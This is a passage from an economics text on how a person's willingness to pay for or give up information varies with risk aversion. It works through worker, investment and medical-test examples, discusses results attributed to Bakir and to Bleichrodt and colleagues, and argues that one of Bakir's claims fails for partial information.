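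### What survives for any more risk-averse person

From the bottom row of the table to the top, the worker gets poorer and therefore more risk-averse about the same job. The buying price rises until her savings reach 2.5, where she is indifferent between staying and leaving, and then falls. The running example showed the same pattern for γ.

The result extends beyond CARA utility because neither the single-crossing argument for workers who would stay nor the matching result for workers who would leave depends on CARA. Both assume that the alternative has a known value and that the fee is the same whatever the worker learns. Under these assumptions, for any group of workers who can be ranked by risk aversion, the value of perfect information rises with risk aversion up to the point of indifference between staying and leaving, and falls beyond it.

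The formula γ* = 2Δ/σ² does not hold in general, because it requires both CARA utility and a normal distribution. In general, the turning point is where the certainty equivalent of the job equals the offer. Outside CARA, that point also depends on wealth, so a worker can cross it by winning or losing money even if her tastes don't change. The split into a risk-neutral benchmark and a fall in the risk premium also becomes less useful, because the two parts add up to the gain in certainty equivalent rather than the fee. For the worker with savings of 10, they add up to 3.89, which is more than the 3.63 she would pay.

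For the selling price, by contrast, Bakir (2015) proves in *Monotonicity of the Selling Price of Information with Risk Aversion* that if two people would both reject a gamble, the more risk-averse one asks less to give up information about it, provided that neither becomes less risk-averse as wealth rises. Without this condition, the payment itself can lead a person to accept the gamble.

The workers with savings of 1 and 2, for example, would both leave the job by default, but the payment for giving up the information would make either of them rich enough to stay. The poorer, more cautious worker asks for 4.03 and the other for 3.94, although the poorer one would pay less to buy the same information. In Bakir's own counterexamples, the two people's prices differ by less than a cent.

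Bakir claims that if two people would both accept a gamble, the more risk-averse one asks a higher selling price for any information that narrows down the outcome, provided the possible loss is limited and risk aversion does not rise with wealth. The paper therefore calls the selling price more predictable than the buying price. Bakir's claim is false for partial information. The earlier project with a possible loss of 20 satisfies all the conditions, and the adviser's partial news was worth less to the more risk-averse worker. Because the buying and selling prices are equal under CARA, that worker's selling price is lower too.

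The mistake is in a lemma that multiplies changes in utility by a larger number and keeps the direction of an inequality. That step is valid for increases in utility but not for decreases, and the outcomes a person would avoid with the information include decreases. The claim is correct for perfect information, because the single-crossing argument also applies to the selling price.

Quadratic utility is an exception for partial information. According to Bakir, it is the only family for which Abbas and colleagues found that, among people who would accept, the buying price rises with risk aversion, and so does the selling price if a small change in wealth would not alter the decision. But quadratic utility implies that people become more cautious as they grow richer, so it describes most investors poorly.

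### Counting the end of uncertainty

Under all these measures, information has value only if it might change a choice. Bleichrodt and colleagues calculate the "ex post" value, which also counts the end of uncertainty, by comparing each possible test result with the certainty equivalent of having no test and averaging the gains and losses.

In the medical example, the patient with γ = 0.2 and a 5 per cent probability of disease values her untreated health at 8.61. If the test finds her healthy, she has 10 for certain, a gain of 1.39. If it finds the disease, she accepts treatment and has 4 for certain, a loss of 4.61. Her average gain is 0.95 × 1.39 − 0.05 × 4.61 = 1.09, which equals the average health benefit of 0.20 plus the whole risk premium of 0.89. But she would give up only 0.84 for the test in advance.

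At a 50 per cent probability of disease, the ex post value is 1.00 + 0.39 = 1.39, compared with an ex ante value of 0.54. The ex post value rises with risk aversion at any probability of disease, because greater risk aversion lowers the certainty equivalent of going untested but does not affect the average health of someone who takes the test.

Bleichrodt and colleagues describe the ex post value as the risk-neutral value of the test plus the patient's risk premium. This description is accurate only when a risk-neutral patient would make the same choice as the actual patient without the test. At a 20 per cent probability, the cautious patient accepts treatment and the risk-neutral one refuses it. The test then raises the cautious patient's average health by 1.6 but is worth only 0.8 to the risk-neutral patient.

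The ex post value is positive even if no treatment exists. The patient at 5 per cent would still have an ex post value of 0.89, her entire risk premium. Under expected-utility theory, the test has no value in that case, because her chance of being sick is the same whether or not she learns the result early. The ex post calculation treats her as risk-averse about the disease but risk-neutral about the test result, although both depend on the same uncertain fact.

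The job worth 6 or 14 shows why this makes the ex post value a bad guide to what a worker should pay. For a worker with γ = 0.2, the ex post value of learning the job's worth is her whole risk premium, 1.45. If she pays 1 to find out, she ends up with 5 instead of 6, or 13 instead of 14, so she knows beforehand that paying will leave her worse off by 1.

It is still worth calculating, because it measures the total gain when someone else can take over the risk of the result, as under the contract for farmers in which the fee depends on the forecast. A health insurer that covers many patients can come close to doing this, because it can average good and bad results across them. Early news may also help a patient with decisions that the model omits, such as how much to save or whether to move house, but the value of that help depends on those decisions and need not equal the risk premium.

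The relief of knowing is harder to value. Bleichrodt and colleagues point to Kőszegi's model of health anxiety as a possible extension and note that information can have negative value in such models. A patient who dreads a bad result may prefer to avoid the test, even though its ex post value is positive.
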